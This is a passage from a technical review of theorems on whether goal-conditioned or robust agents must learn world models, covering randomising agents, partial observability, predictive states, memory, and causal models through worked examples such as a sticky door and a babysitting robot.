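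Letcher and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Agents that earned more reward almost always had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. This doesn't prove that doing well required an accurate model, because a larger network could have improved reward and model accuracy independently. The method also needs access to the Q-values, and the arm moves without randomness. Letcher and colleagues have not tested the method in very large finite environments.

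### Agents that toss a coin

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never randomises. Suppose instead that a robot tosses a fair coin to decide which side of each bet to take, and then plays that side as well as possible. If one side has a chance F of succeeding, the other has a chance 1 − F, so the robot succeeds with probability

½F + ½(1 − F) = ½

The best achievable chance is at most 1, so the robot's failure rate on these bets is at most ½. It is much lower on close bets. At k = 14, the better side has a 55.3% chance, so the failure rate is only about 0.10. But the robot would toss the same coin whatever the door was like, so we can learn nothing about the door from its bets. If a robot with a δ of ½ never randomised, 50 attempts would be enough to estimate the probability to within about 0.092.

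Cifuentes proves that an agent can't hide its knowledge this way if its failure rate is below ½. The questioner now needs to know which side the agent *favours*, meaning takes more often. An agent that doesn't favour the better side succeeds at most half the time, but the standard requires it to succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the better side would. It must therefore favour the better side whenever that side's chance of success is above 1/(2(1 − δ)).

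With δ = 0.1, this cutoff is about 0.556. At the sticky door, the robot must favour "more than k" for every k up to 13, and "at most k" from 15 onwards. It can favour either at k = 14.

For n attempts, Cifuentes's general bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n

where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ). For the sticky door with 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.113, compared with 0.068 for an agent that never randomises. With δ = 0.4 it rises to about 0.167, and it grows without limit as δ approaches ½. For any fixed δ below ½, the error still shrinks to zero as the number of attempts grows.

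Cifuentes thinks it is reasonable that randomising agents reveal less, because randomised methods often require less understanding of a problem. For example, one randomised test for prime numbers uses fairly simple facts about remainders, while a fast test without randomness relies on deeper algebra.

The limit of ½ applies because each bet has two sides, as Cifuentes points out. A robot that chooses at random would do worse on a goal with four alternatives, such as using its first two actions to choose whether the door will open 0–5, 6–24, 25–37 or 38–50 times in 50 attempts. At the sticky door, the number of openings has about a 99.7% chance of falling in the second range. A robot choosing at random would succeed only a quarter of the time, giving it a δ of about 0.75. Random choice therefore meets a standard of δ = ½ on the two-sided bets, but wouldn't meet it on *every* goal up to a sufficient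 depth.

### When only the average has to be good

Nayebi published a theorem in August 2026 that allows agents to randomise and limits only their average failure rate. It starts with the cost of a wrong bet. Suppose the better side has a chance of ½ + m, where m is the *margin*, so the worse side has a chance of ½ − m. If the agent takes the worse side with probability w, its chance of success falls by 2mw. Dividing by the best achievable chance gives a failure rate of at least

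δ = 4mw / (1 + 2m)

Wrong bets cost little when the two sides are close and much more when they are far apart. For any bet with a margin of at least γ, this gives the limit

w ≤ δ/c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ)

With γ = 0.25, for example, the better side has at least a 75% chance of winning, and c(γ) is 2/3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on such a bet takes the wrong side with probability at most 0.15.

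Nayebi also replaces the search for the first switch with a different way to estimate the transition probability. The questioner adds up the probabilities that the agent bets "more than k" at each threshold, subtracts ½, and divides by n. A perfect robot at the sticky door bets "more than k" at the 15 thresholds from 0 to 14, so the estimate is 14.5/50, or 0.29. One wrong bet can change this estimate by at most 0.02, whereas with the original method, a robot that got only the k = 0 bet wrong would give an estimate of 0, as if the door never opened. For the robot that tosses a coin, the new estimate is 0.5 at every door, which is correct only if the door opens half the time.

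The proof then limits the total effect of wrong bets:

1. When the margin is below γ, the bet is too close for the failure rate to say much, so the proof assumes that the agent could get all such bets wrong. By Chebyshev's inequality, their thresholds lie within t standard deviations of the average count, where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). There are therefore at most about 2t√(nP(1 − P)) of them.
2. For the remaining bets, the total probability of taking the wrong side is at most the sum of the failure rates divided by c(γ).
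3. Adding these two amounts and dividing by n limits the error in the estimate.

If δ̄ is the average failure rate on the bets about one transition, the resulting bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ 2t√(P(1 − P)/n) + δ̄/c(γ) + a term of order 1/n

Nayebi averages this over all transitions, so the theorem limits the average error in the whole model.

For the sticky door, let P = 0.3, n = 50, δ̄ = 0.1 and γ = 0.25. The first term is about 0.22 and the second is 0.15, so the bound is about 0.37 if we ignore the 1/n term. Other values of γ barely improve the bound. Under the worst-case assumption, it was 0.068. With an error of up to 0.37, the estimate could be anywhere between 0 and 0.67. Someone who ignored the robot and guessed 0.5 would be off by 0.2.

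The bound overstates how far wrong the estimate can be. An average failure rate of 0.1 over 51 bets gives the robot a total allowance of 5.1. The robot moves the estimate furthest by getting the closest bets on one side wrong first. Seven wrong bets, at thresholds 8 to 14, use almost exactly the whole allowance and lower the estimate to 0.15. The largest possible error is therefore about 0.15.

The table compares the bounds for the sticky door, with failure rates of 0.1 in the last three rows:

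| Standard | Can the agent randomise? | Bound for 50 attempts | Limit as attempts increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | No | 0.02 | 0 |
| Worst case, Richens and colleagues | No | 0.068 | 0 |
| Worst case, Cifuentes | Yes | 0.113 | 0 |
| Average case, Nayebi | Yes | 0.37 | About 0.1 |

Under the average-case standard, the estimate can stay wrong no matter how many attempts the bets involve. The robot that bets as if the chance were 0.2 takes the wrong side whenever k is between about 20% and 30% of n. When n is large, it loses nearly all of those bets almost every time, but they make up a tenth of the total, so its average failure rate and the error in the estimate both stay near 0.1. The worst-case standard would exclude this robot, because its failure rate on some goals approaches 1.

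The average-case standard is more realistic because it accepts agents with slightly wrong models. It is also easier to test. A tester can estimate an average failure rate from a random sample of goals, but a sample can't rule out a single complete failure among the roughly 100,000 test goals in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions.

A low average failure rate can also hide ignorance about particular transitions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With an average failure rate of 0.1, an agent could fail every bet on 200 of them, including any that lead to serious accidents.

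An agent that always bets on "at most k", as if no transition ever happened, could meet this standard without knowing anything about the environment. For a transition with probability P, it is wrong at roughly a fraction P of the thresholds. Since the 20 probabilities for each state and action add up to 1, its average failure rate is only about 0.05. Nayebi's theorem still holds for this agent, because a model with every probability set to zero has an average error of 0.05. In an environment with many states, an average failure rate shows that an agent knows much about the environment only if it is well below one divided by the number of states.

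## What if the agent sees only part of the environment?

The theorems on goal-conditioned agents have so far assumed that the agent sees the state. Most real agents face *partial observability*, which means they receive only signals about the state. For example, a camera may show that a door is closed but not whether its latch is loose. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent would have to learn about such hidden variables to be equally capable.

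Hidden states cause trouble because different hidden workings can produce the same observations. Suppose a closed door has an internal latch that is either loose or tight, and the latch settles at random after every action. A push never opens the door while the latch is tight. Two doors might differ as follows:

- Door A's latch is loose 30% of the time, and a push then always opens the door.
- Door B's latch is loose 60% of the time, and a push then opens the door half the time.

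Both doors open on 30% of pushes, whatever happened before. A robot that sees only "open" or "closed" could never find out by experiment which door it had. Any policy would also do equally well with either door on every goal about what the robot sees, so we can't tell from a policy that is good at such goals which transition function is true.

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, compare this situation to the philosophers' brain in a vat, which can't tell whether its signals come from a body or a computer. They want to build simulated worlds for testing AI systems, and the ambiguity is useful because a tester can choose the most convenient of all the worlds that the agent couldn't tell apart, however intelligent it is.

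### A robot in the dark

Cifuentes proved that his theorem for agents that may randomise still holds under partial observability, with the same bound on the error. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent.

The proof works because the goals still refer to the hidden states. Suppose the robot stands at the sticky door in total darkness and can't sense the door in any other way. The questioner asks it to bet on whether the door will open on more than 14 of 50 attempts, where an attempt is a push of the closed door. After placing its bet, the robot can toss a coin at every step to decide whether to push or pull. If it keeps going, it will eventually make all 50 attempts. Each attempt opens the door with probability 0.3, so the number of openings has the same binomial distribution as before. The robot can't improve on these odds, because even a robot that sees everything can't.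 The best bets are therefore the same as in the light, and the questioner can recover the 0.3 in the same way.

The same argument covers any finite environment in which every state can be reached from every other, since an agent acting at random will eventually make any attempt as many times as necessary. In one of Cifuentes's examples, acting at random eventually succeeds where a simple fixed rule fails. The agent has to take one action in the first state and a different action in the second, but the two states look alike, so an agent without memory that always responds to the same observation in the same way never gets through.

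The robot could not have learned the 0.3 from its own observations, because it observes nothing about the door in the dark. A designer could have supplied the number, or someone who could see the door could have rewarded the robot's successes during training. Cifuentes notes that the robot can even achieve a goal without knowing that it has.

Doors A and B show how much depends on how the goals are worded. If the robot has to bet on how many of 50 pushes made while the latch is loose will open the door, the answer is all 50 for door A but only about 25 for door B. No single policy can bet well on this at both doors. A competent robot's bets would therefore reveal which door it had, even though the robot sees nothing that distinguishes the two.

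Cifuentes notes that the conclusion can fail if the goals refer to observations instead. In the dark, the robot always achieves "eventually observe darkness" and always fails at "eventually observe light". Goals about its own actions don't depend on the door. The robot can therefore do as well as possible on every goal about its actions and observations while knowing nothing about the door, and would behave the same way if pushes worked 90% of the time. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover when the observations are informative but incomplete.

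He also warns that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false. A robot that tosses a coin takes about 130 steps on average to complete 50 attempts at the sticky door, while one that sees the door takes about 65. This difference matters only if delay is penalized, because the value of each side of the bet then depends on how quickly the agent can complete it, as well as on how often pushes work.

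### Predictions in place of hidden states

Nayebi instead tests the agent only on predictions of what it will observe. A *test* consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible observations. The test succeeds if the agent takes those actions and then observes something in the set. The probability of success depends on the agent's *history*, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. The *predictive state* after a history is the list of these probabilities for all the tests under consideration.

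The garage door's only button reverses it. At dusk, a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time reports whether the door is open. It is then dark until morning, when a camera shows the door. If the sensor reports "open", the chance of seeing an open door in the morning is 0.9 if nobody presses the button, 0.1 after one press and 0.9 after two. The first probability determines the others, so it alone describes the whole predictive state.

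Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, develop this way of describing an environment, in which predictions for a small set of *core tests* determine the predictions for all others. They show that it can be more general than a description based on hidden states, since three core tests are enough for one system that no model with a finite number of hidden states can reproduce. Rosas and colleagues show that grouping all histories with the same predicted futures gives the smallest possible model that uses only past information. For doors A and B, this model has two states, "open" and "closed", and leaves out the latch.

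In Nayebi's theorems, the agent bets on each test by reporting whether it expects the test to succeed. The report doesn't affect the environment, and the agent must then carry out the prescribed actions. As in a fully visible environment, when one outcome is clearly more likely, an agent with a low average failure rate must usually bet on it.

Even perfect bets don't determine the predictive state. Suppose the button is broken, so the door stays as it is. If the door is more likely to be open than closed, a perfect agent bets on seeing it open, whether the chance is 60% or 90%. Asking the agent to bet on 50 looks at the door doesn't help, because every look will show the same thing. At the sticky door, each push was a fresh attempt, so the agent's bets on the number of successes could be used to estimate the chance that a push would work.

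Nayebi restores the scale with lotteries, as in the case of one-step goals. The estimated probability is the fraction of lotteries to which the agent prefers the test. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average failure rate of δ̄, the average squared error is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries, a perfect agent's choices give a typical error of at most 0.05. If the average failure rate is 0.01, the limit rises to 0.15.

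These estimates cover only the histories and tests that someone has asked about. Nayebi also recovers the rules by which each action and observation updates the predictions, so the model can be run forward. This requires stronger conditions: a finite set of core tests, updates that follow linear equations, and accurate answers from a suitable range of histories.

### Two histories that need different memories

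Nayebi's last main theorem concerns what the agent must remember. Two histories are *aliased* if they leave the agent's memory in the same state. At night, the garage controller observes only darkness, whatever the sensor reported at dusk. Suppose someone asks it to bet on whether one press of the button will leave the door closed in the morning. The chance that the door will be closed is 0.9 if the sensor reported "open" and 0.1 if it reported "closed".

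A controller with the same memory in both cases must bet on "closed" with the same probability, x. Its chances of winning are then

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) after "open", and 0.1x + 0.9(1 − x) after "closed"

The forgetful controller's chances of winning average ½ for any x, while a controller that remembers the report can win 90% of the time. The forgetful controller therefore has an average failure rate of 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44.

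The theorem generalises this calculation. Take a distribution over pairs of histories that end in the same observation, and a distribution over tests. Assume that the agent's bets depend on its history only through its memory. Let q be the probability that a random pair and test satisfy two conditions:

1. The two histories leave the agent's memory in the same state.
2. The test has a chance of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other.

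The agent's average failure rate over both histories is then at least

q × 2γ/(1 + 2γ)

In the garage example γ is 0.4, so a controller with an average failure rate of 0.02 can confuse such histories in at most 4.5% of cases. Unlike Wentworth's result about stored summaries, this theorem does not assume exact optimality or the smallest possible memory. Nayebi also shows that if two agents store only the distinctions that matter for these bets, and their failure rates approach zero, their memories must match up to a relabelling.

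Two histories count as having "different futures" here only if the chance of an outcome is above one half after one history and below one half after the other. If a door is 90% likely to be closed after one history and 60% likely to be closed after another, the best bet is the same after both. The controller could then forget which history occurred without contradicting the theorem, even though the risk of an open door is four times as high after the second.

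Nayebi also applies the argument to agents whose tasks come in different regimes, and likens the memory these agents need to the emotional states that influence an animal's behaviour across many tasks. The mathematics requires much less than this comparison suggests. A garage controller that stored whether the owner was on holiday would satisfy the theorem if the right bets depended on that information.

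### Acting well without forecasting well

The objection that the test goals are just bets also applies to these reports. Nayebi says that allowing reports loses no generality, because any agent could privately commit to one of two plans before acting.

The proof assumes only that the agent's bets are good, and nothing about its memory, so it isn't circular. In some tasks, the agent's actions can also replace explicit forecasts. If the garage controller has to end with the door closed, it should press the button after "open" but not after "closed". A controller that forgot the sensor's report would get this wrong half the time.

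But reporting a prediction can require more memory than the task does. Suppose the garage has a separate "close" button. The controller can press it every night, ignoring the sensor, and the door will always end up closed. To bet on where the door would be if it did nothing, the controller would need to remember the sensor's reading. The theorem would show that a controller good at these bets has this memory, but a controller can be perfect at closing the door without it. For ordinary tasks, the argument therefore shows only that the agent must remember differences that change which action is best.

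### What resets add

In a fully visible environment, an agent can return to a state and try the same action again. When it sees only part of the environment, what it should expect depends on its history, which grows as it acts, so it can't return to an earlier one. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav assume that the environment can be reset after each episode. (POMDPs are the standard mathematical description of environments with hidden states.) Resets make it possible to recreate a history and probe the agent from the same point many times. Goyal and Yadav show that, with resets, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of what it will observe.

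An exact sequence of readings can take a very long time to recur. Suppose the garage sensor takes 20 independent readings of a door that doesn't move, and two of them are wrong. If the door is open on half of all evenings, that sequence recurs about once in 1,300 episodes. With 40 readings, four of them wrong, it recurs about once in 900,000.

Goyal and Yadav therefore accept any history that leads to nearly the same *belief state*, meaning nearly the same probabilities for the hidden states. This adds a small, bounded error but needs exponentially fewer samples. In the garage, 12 "open" readings out of 20 are enough to make an open door more than 99.9% likely. About half of all episodes qualify if any such sequence is accepted.

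Resets are easy to arrange in a game or simulation, but much harder in a house once a robot has broken a vase.

### Which hidden facts remain out of reach?

The results recover different things, as doors A and B show:

| Result | What it recovers | Can it tell door A from door B? |
|---|---|---|
| Cifuentes | The hidden transition function | Yes, because the goals can mention the latch |
| Nayebi, with lotteries | The chance of each observation tested | No, it gives 0.3 for both |
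| Nayebi, on memory | Differences between histories that the memory must preserve | No |
| Goyal and Yadav | A model of how observations follow from actions | No |

For many purposes the latch doesn't matter, because it never affects what the robot can expect to see. But some tasks depend on facts that don't affect later observations. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, give the example of a robot that carries loads along a corridor of five cells. It picks up a load at one end and earns a reward for delivering it to the other. The robot can see whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or somewhere between, but not whether it is carrying a load.

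This environment has ten hidden states, one for each combination of position and load, but five core tests are enough to predict every observation. Suppose the robot is in the middle cell. It has a load if it came from the loading end, but not if it came from the unloading end. It should expect the same observations in both cases, so its predictive state is the same. But going to the unloading end earns a reward only if it has a load.

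Baisero and Amato prove that, in environments like this, no function of the predictive state can give the right expected rewards. The robot has to remember which end it visited last to do its job, but tests about future observations would never show whether it does.

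## Does adapting to a changed environment require a causal model?

The agents so far have faced many goals in an environment whose workings stay the same. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, instead give the agent one task and change the environment. They prove that an agent that copes with a large enough set of changes must have learned a *causal model*, which also describes how the environment would behave if someone changed a variable from outside.

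Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment. The doctor can't relearn the job by making random decisions and seeing who recovers. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

### A dog, a baby and an intervention

Suppose a babysitting robot decides each night whether to go to the nursery. It scores 1 if it goes and the baby is awake, or if it stays away and the baby is asleep. Otherwise it scores 0. It has to decide before it hears anything. The family has kept a record of 30 nights:

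| | Baby awake | Baby asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Dog barks | 8 | 2 |
| Dog quiet | 4 | 16 |

The dog may wake the baby, or the baby may set off the dog. Both explanations fit the table exactly, and a record of 30,000 similar nights wouldn't show which is right.

An *intervention*, a change made to a variable from outside, can show which causes the other. Suppose the family keeps the dog quiet. If the dog wakes the baby, the baby will be awake on 20% of nights, as it was on the quiet nights in the table. If the baby makes the dog bark, the baby will still be awake on 40% of nights.

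A *local intervention* changes a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables. Examples are keeping the dog quiet and moving an object ten centimetres to the left. Richens and Everitt use only local interventions because other kinds can presuppose the causal structure. For example, "Wake the baby whenever the dog barks" makes no sense if the dog barks only after the baby wakes. A *mixture* of interventions is a random choice among them with known probabilities.

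### Finding the flip point

To find out how the dog affects the baby, a questioner can give the robot a mixture. With probability q the family keeps the dog quiet, and otherwise it wakes the baby. The robot knows q but not which of the two the family did. If the baby is awake with probability p when the dog is kept quiet, its overall chance of being awake is

qp + (1 − q)

When q is 0, the baby is certainly awake and the robot should go. When q is 1, the chance is p, so the robot should stay away if p is below one half. In between, the best decision flips when the overall chance is exactly one half, which gives

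p = 1 − 1/(2q)

If the robot flips at q = 0.625, then p is 0.2, so the dog wakes the baby. If it flipped at q = 0.833, p would be 0.4, and keeping the dog quiet would make no difference.

The questioner can confirm this by making the dog bark instead and mixing that with whichever intervention on the baby reverses the robot's best decision. The result will be 0.8 if the dog wakes the baby and again 0.4 if it doesn't.

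The questioner can then use another flip point to learn that the baby is awake 40% of the time when nobody interferes with the dog. If the dog barks with probability r, then 0.2(1 − r) + 0.8r = 0.4, so r is one third. Richens and Everitt extend this to longer chains of causes. They start from the score and work backwards one variable at a time, holding every variable outside the chain fixed. For an optimal agent, this gives all the probabilities and the full causal graph, which shows what directly affects what, but only for variables that influence the score, directly or through what the agent sees. If the baby set off the dog instead, the robot wouldn't need to know anything about the dog.

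We can infer exact probabilities from the robot's choices, even though it makes a single decision and never plans ahead. A myopic agent's choices gave only a ranking of its actions until lotteries with known odds provided a scale. Here the known value of q provides the scale.

### Robots that are slightly wrong

Richens and Everitt also cover agents whose expected score falls short of the best possible by up to δ. Here δ is a difference in score, whereas in the 2025 theorem it is a fraction of the best achievable score. If δ is 0.05, the robot can choose wrongly only while the baby's chance of being awake is between 0.475 and 0.525, so it must flip between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656. This puts the estimate of p between 0.16 and 0.24. Doubling δ to 0.1 makes the range roughly twice as wide, from 0.11 to 0.27. In general, the error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

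This error can hide weak causes. If barking raised the baby's chance of being awake only from 20% to 22%, we might not be able to tell from the choices of a robot with a δ of 0.05 that the dog had any effect.

*Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a detailed walkthrough of the argument, identifies three unstated assumptions in this part of the proof: a near-optimal agent doesn't randomise, it does nearly as well as possible for every observation it might receive, and its flip points are slightly shifted versions of the optimal ones.

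Two of these hardly matter for the babysitting robot. If the robot randomises, the questioner can record which decision it takes more often. This at most doubles the range of chances over which the robot can favour the wrong decision. With only two decisions, any erratic switching has to happen within that range. The assumption about observations is harder to avoid. An agent with low average regret could still choose badly whenever it saw something rare, so its choices in those cases might be misleading.

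Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two binary hidden variables. They used the choices of simulated agents to recover the causal graph and the joint probabilities of the hidden variables. They measured how the average errors varied with the agents' regret and compared them with the errors from random guessing. The simulation shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold. But two variables allow only three causal graphs (the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither causes the other), so the result is weak evidence about environments with many variables.

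The paper also proves the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies for changed environments, with regret that grows in proportion to the model's error. Because doing well under interventions is equivalent to having causal knowledge, Richens and colleagues later warned that using intervention tests to prove an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning.

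### How much must change?

The theorem requires the agent to cope with every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. If the family only intervenes on the baby, the robot's best decisions are the same whether the dog wakes the baby or the baby sets off the dog, so its choices can't reveal which is true. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer changes to reveal some causal knowledge, but not the whole model.

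The requirement grows quickly as variables are added. In an environment with 20 two-valued variables, finding out how one depends on the others can mean fixing the other 19 in each of about half a million combinations. The agent has to choose well in all of them, though most may never occur outside the test.

The list of variables must also include every common cause. Thunder might wake both the dog and the baby, for example, and a questioner who left it out could misread the relationship between the dog waking and the baby waking. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* objects that the recovered model depends on which variables the questioner chooses, whereas an agent's own model should have its own concepts. The mathematics still holds, but the recovered graph needn't resemble anything the agent uses.

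The proof sometimes has to hide variables from the agent, which Richens and Everitt count as a local intervention. The same post argues that this changes the structure of the environment, because fixing a variable at a constant value would also affect everything that depends on it. The objection seems right, though the post says the requirement to hide variables is fairly reasonable if the questioner controls the agent's inputs.

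### Who tells the agent what has changed?

The proof treats the agent as a *policy oracle*, which takes a description of an intervention and returns a policy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same definition and calls an agent "robustly capable" if its policy is optimal after every change.

*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* compares this to giving the agent a sense organ outside the world. The babysitting robot hears nothing before it decides, yet it knows the exact value of q. Real agents have to detect changes through their ordinary senses.

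One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that adapting to an unknown change is strictly harder than adapting to a known one. An agent that can adapt without being told about the change could be told and ignore the information, so the theorem applies to it as well. The reply is logically correct, but few agents can meet the standard without being told. If barking wakes the baby, the babysitting robot should go when someone makes the dog bark and stay away on an ordinary night. But it hears nothing before it decides, so it can't distinguish the two cases unless it is told.

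The reply also doesn't show that an agent needs a causal model before the change. Suppose the robot can listen for a few weeks after the family takes the dog away. It can learn that the baby is now awake on 20% of nights, even if it never knew that the dog was responsible. Richens and Everitt focus on agents that must adapt without retraining. For agents that can learn from each new environment, their result implies only that the original data and the new data together must determine the causal model.

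The theorem limits what training can achieve for agents that can't learn from the new environment. A robot trained only on the family's table can't be sure of choosing well when someone makes the dog bark, because the table fits two explanations. If the dog wakes the baby, the baby will be awake with probability 0.8 and the robot should go. If the baby sets off the dog, the probability is still 0.4 and the robot should stay away.

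An agent can also work out, while acting, what has changed in its environment. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that tracks both the likely state of the environment and the likely change to it. But this planner starts with a causal model, so it shows how such a model can help, not that one is necessary.

### Known scores and unlucky coincidences

The questioner must also know how the agent's task is scored. Suppose missing an awake baby is three times as bad as an unnecessary visit. The robot should then visit whenever the chance that the baby is awake exceeds 25%, and its decision will flip at q = 0.9375. A questioner who thought the two mistakes were equally bad would conclude that the baby is awake on 47% of nights when the dog is quiet, instead of the correct 20%.

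Another condition is that no single decision is best in every situation. If unnecessary visits carry no penalty, the robot can go every night and ignore both the dog and the baby. This condition rules out cases like the regulator that always closes the blackout blind.

Even then, the theorem covers only "almost all" environments. Richens and Everitt give an example in which one variable affects the spread of another but not its average. If the score depends only on the average, the first variable never affects which decision is best, so the agent can ignore it. Such exceptions require exact coincidences in the environment's probabilities, so drawing those probabilities at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of producing one.

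Real environments needn't look like draws from such a distribution. The sticky door, for example, has many probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. A result that holds for "almost all" cases may therefore not hold for a particular machine.

### Decisions that change the environment

The 2024 proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect any environment variable that influences the score. This holds for a program that labels photographs, and for the babysitting robot if its visits never wake the baby, but not for a robot at a sticky door or most other agents that act in the world. Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption mainly simplified the proof.

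Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version of the result that allows mediation, meaning that the decision can affect the score through the environment. The workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), sets out the method and its conditions. The method uses the same flip points, but the questioner has to know in advance which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and with what probabilities.

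The method requires a lot of prior knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, an agent sees what month it is and controls a sprinkler. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler can make the grass wet. The agent is rewarded for wet grass and penalized for using the sprinkler. Under the method's conditions, the questioner must already know every causal link in this example, and how likely the grass is to be wet with or without rain and the sprinkler. The main thing left to find is the chance of rain in each month. The method therefore assumes knowledge of what the agent's actions do, which is what the 2025 theorem recovers.

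The condition is weaker for tasks with many steps. If an action changes the environment only at the next step, the questioner doesn't need to know its effects in advance, because the method uses only the current step's reward, which such an action can't influence through the environment. The method can then recover the causal links both within a step and from one step to the next. The workshop proof still requires exactly optimal decisions, and Ceriscioli and Mohan describe the extension to imperfect agents as work in progress. Causal recovery is therefore possible when actions affect the environment, but few agents or questioners are likely to meet the conditions.

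### New goals need less causal knowledge than new environments

An agent that can handle every change to its environment has the information in a causal model, which is enough to plan for any goal there. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent that can pursue any goal may still lack the information to handle every change. In their example, the state consists of two variables, X and Y, that take their values at the same time. The transition function gives the probability of each combination at the next step, and almost any such function is compatible both with X causing Y and with Y causing X.

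The dog and the baby illustrate this if each night is one step. Suppose the chances in the table apply every night, whatever the robot does. A robot that knows these chances can bet as well as possible on how many of the next 50 nights will have a barking dog and a sleeping baby. It can do as well as possible on every goal about the two of them without knowing which one disturbs the other, which it will need to know only if someone removes the dog.

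The difference depends partly on what the robot can do. If it can take the dog outside, the effect on the baby is part of the transition function, and a robot competent at every deep goal must know it. The difference also shrinks with finer time steps, because if the dog barks at one step and the baby wakes at the next, the transition function can show the dog's influence. Handling new goals therefore requires knowing what the agent's own actions do, while handling new environments also requires knowing what would happen if someone else changed things the agent can't.

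### Would the other arm have worked?

Nayebi makes the first half of this precise. If choosing an action has the same effect as an outsider forcing it, then an agent with low average regret on the test bets reveals the approximate effects of its actions. Any difference between choosing and forcing adds to the error. Nayebi notes that this result reaches the same level of causal knowledge as the 2024 theorem while assuming less about the agent's competence. But it covers only the agent's own actions, while the 2024 theorem covers interventions on every relevant variable.

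Neither result reaches *counterfactuals*, which concern what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose a robot can push the sticky door with its left or right arm, and either arm opens it 30% of the time. It pushes with the left arm and the door stays closed. Whether the right arm would have worked depends on why pushes fail:

- If the latch is loose 30% of the time and either arm can then open the door, the right arm would also have failed.
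- If each arm's success depends on its own separate source of chance, the right arm would have had a 30% chance.
- If the two arms never work at the same moment, the right arm would have had a 43% chance, because its 30% falls entirely within the 70% of occasions when the left arm fails.

All three doors have the same transition function, so even if a robot is perfect at every goal, we can't tell from its choices which door it has. Nayebi proves that this problem is general, so recovering counterfactuals requires extra information about the sources of randomness and how they link the outcomes of different actions. The exception is an environment without randomness, where knowing what each action does is enough to know what it would have done.

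## Do the theorems hold in large or irreversible environments?

The sticky door is finite, *stationary* (its probabilities never change) and *communicating* (every state can be reached from every other), as the 2025 theorem requires. But most environments where people want to use capable agents are enormous, change over time, and allow irreversible mistakes.

### How fast the questions multiply

An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions. With 51 bets for each transition, the full set contains 102,000 bets. The number of bets grows with the square of the number of states, because each transition links two states. A house with 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether each door is open and each light is on, has 2³⁰ states, or about a billion. With 5 actions, it has about 6 × 10¹⁸ transitions. Binary search needs only about six questions per transition, but at a million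 questions per second, covering them all would still take about a million years.

The theorem still holds for the house. Its error bound doesn't depend on the number of states, and it proves only that the policy determines the transition function, however long it would take to compute that function from the policy.

The proof needs a finite environment because the agent must be able to return to the closed door for every attempt. An agent that keeps trying is certain to get back in a finite communicating environment, but may not in an infinite one. Suppose each push throws the robot onto the first stair of an endless staircase, where every step takes it up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3. The robot can get from any stair to any other, but its chance of ever returning to the door is only 50%. If that chance also depended on whether the door had opened, the robot's bets would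 reflect it as well as the 0.3.

Even when an agent is certain to return to a state, the return can take a very long time. If a robot wandered around the house at random, took one step per second and spent equal time in every state, it would return to any given state about once every 34 years. Fifty attempts would take at least 1,700 years. Taking this long still counts as success because the goals have no deadline. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study infinite environments because they expect that a real agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice.

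### A world bigger than the agent

Whether an agent can meet the theorem's standard in a large environment depends on how regular the environment is. Suppose a control panel has 30 switches and two buttons, and the settings of the switches determine which button opens a door. If the left button works whenever the first switch is up, the agent needs only that one rule. If a coin toss decided the correct button for each combination of settings, the agent has to store about a billion bits, or 134 megabytes. With 60 switches, it would need about 144,000 terabytes.

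An agent with too little memory will press the wrong button for some settings. If someone asks it to open the door at the next step in one of those settings, it will certainly fail at a goal it could certainly have achieved. Its failure rate is therefore 1, and the theorem, though still true, guarantees nothing about this agent.

Javed and Sutton's *big world hypothesis* (2024) holds that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with Huh and colleagues' *platonic representation hypothesis* (2024), which holds that neural networks favour simple explanations of their data and that larger networks converge on similar ones. The two hypotheses suggest different expectations about the control panel. If the real world has a simple enough rule, a large network might find it in training and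 then act well in unfamiliar situations. If it doesn't, no amount of training will produce a fixed policy that is close to optimal everywhere.

An agent's model is also limited when the agent is part of the environment it models. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that a fully detailed model of such an environment would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that paradoxes of self-reference make a fully accurate model impossible in a certain sense, as well as impractical. For example, if a robot always does the opposite of what its model predicts, the prediction can't be right.

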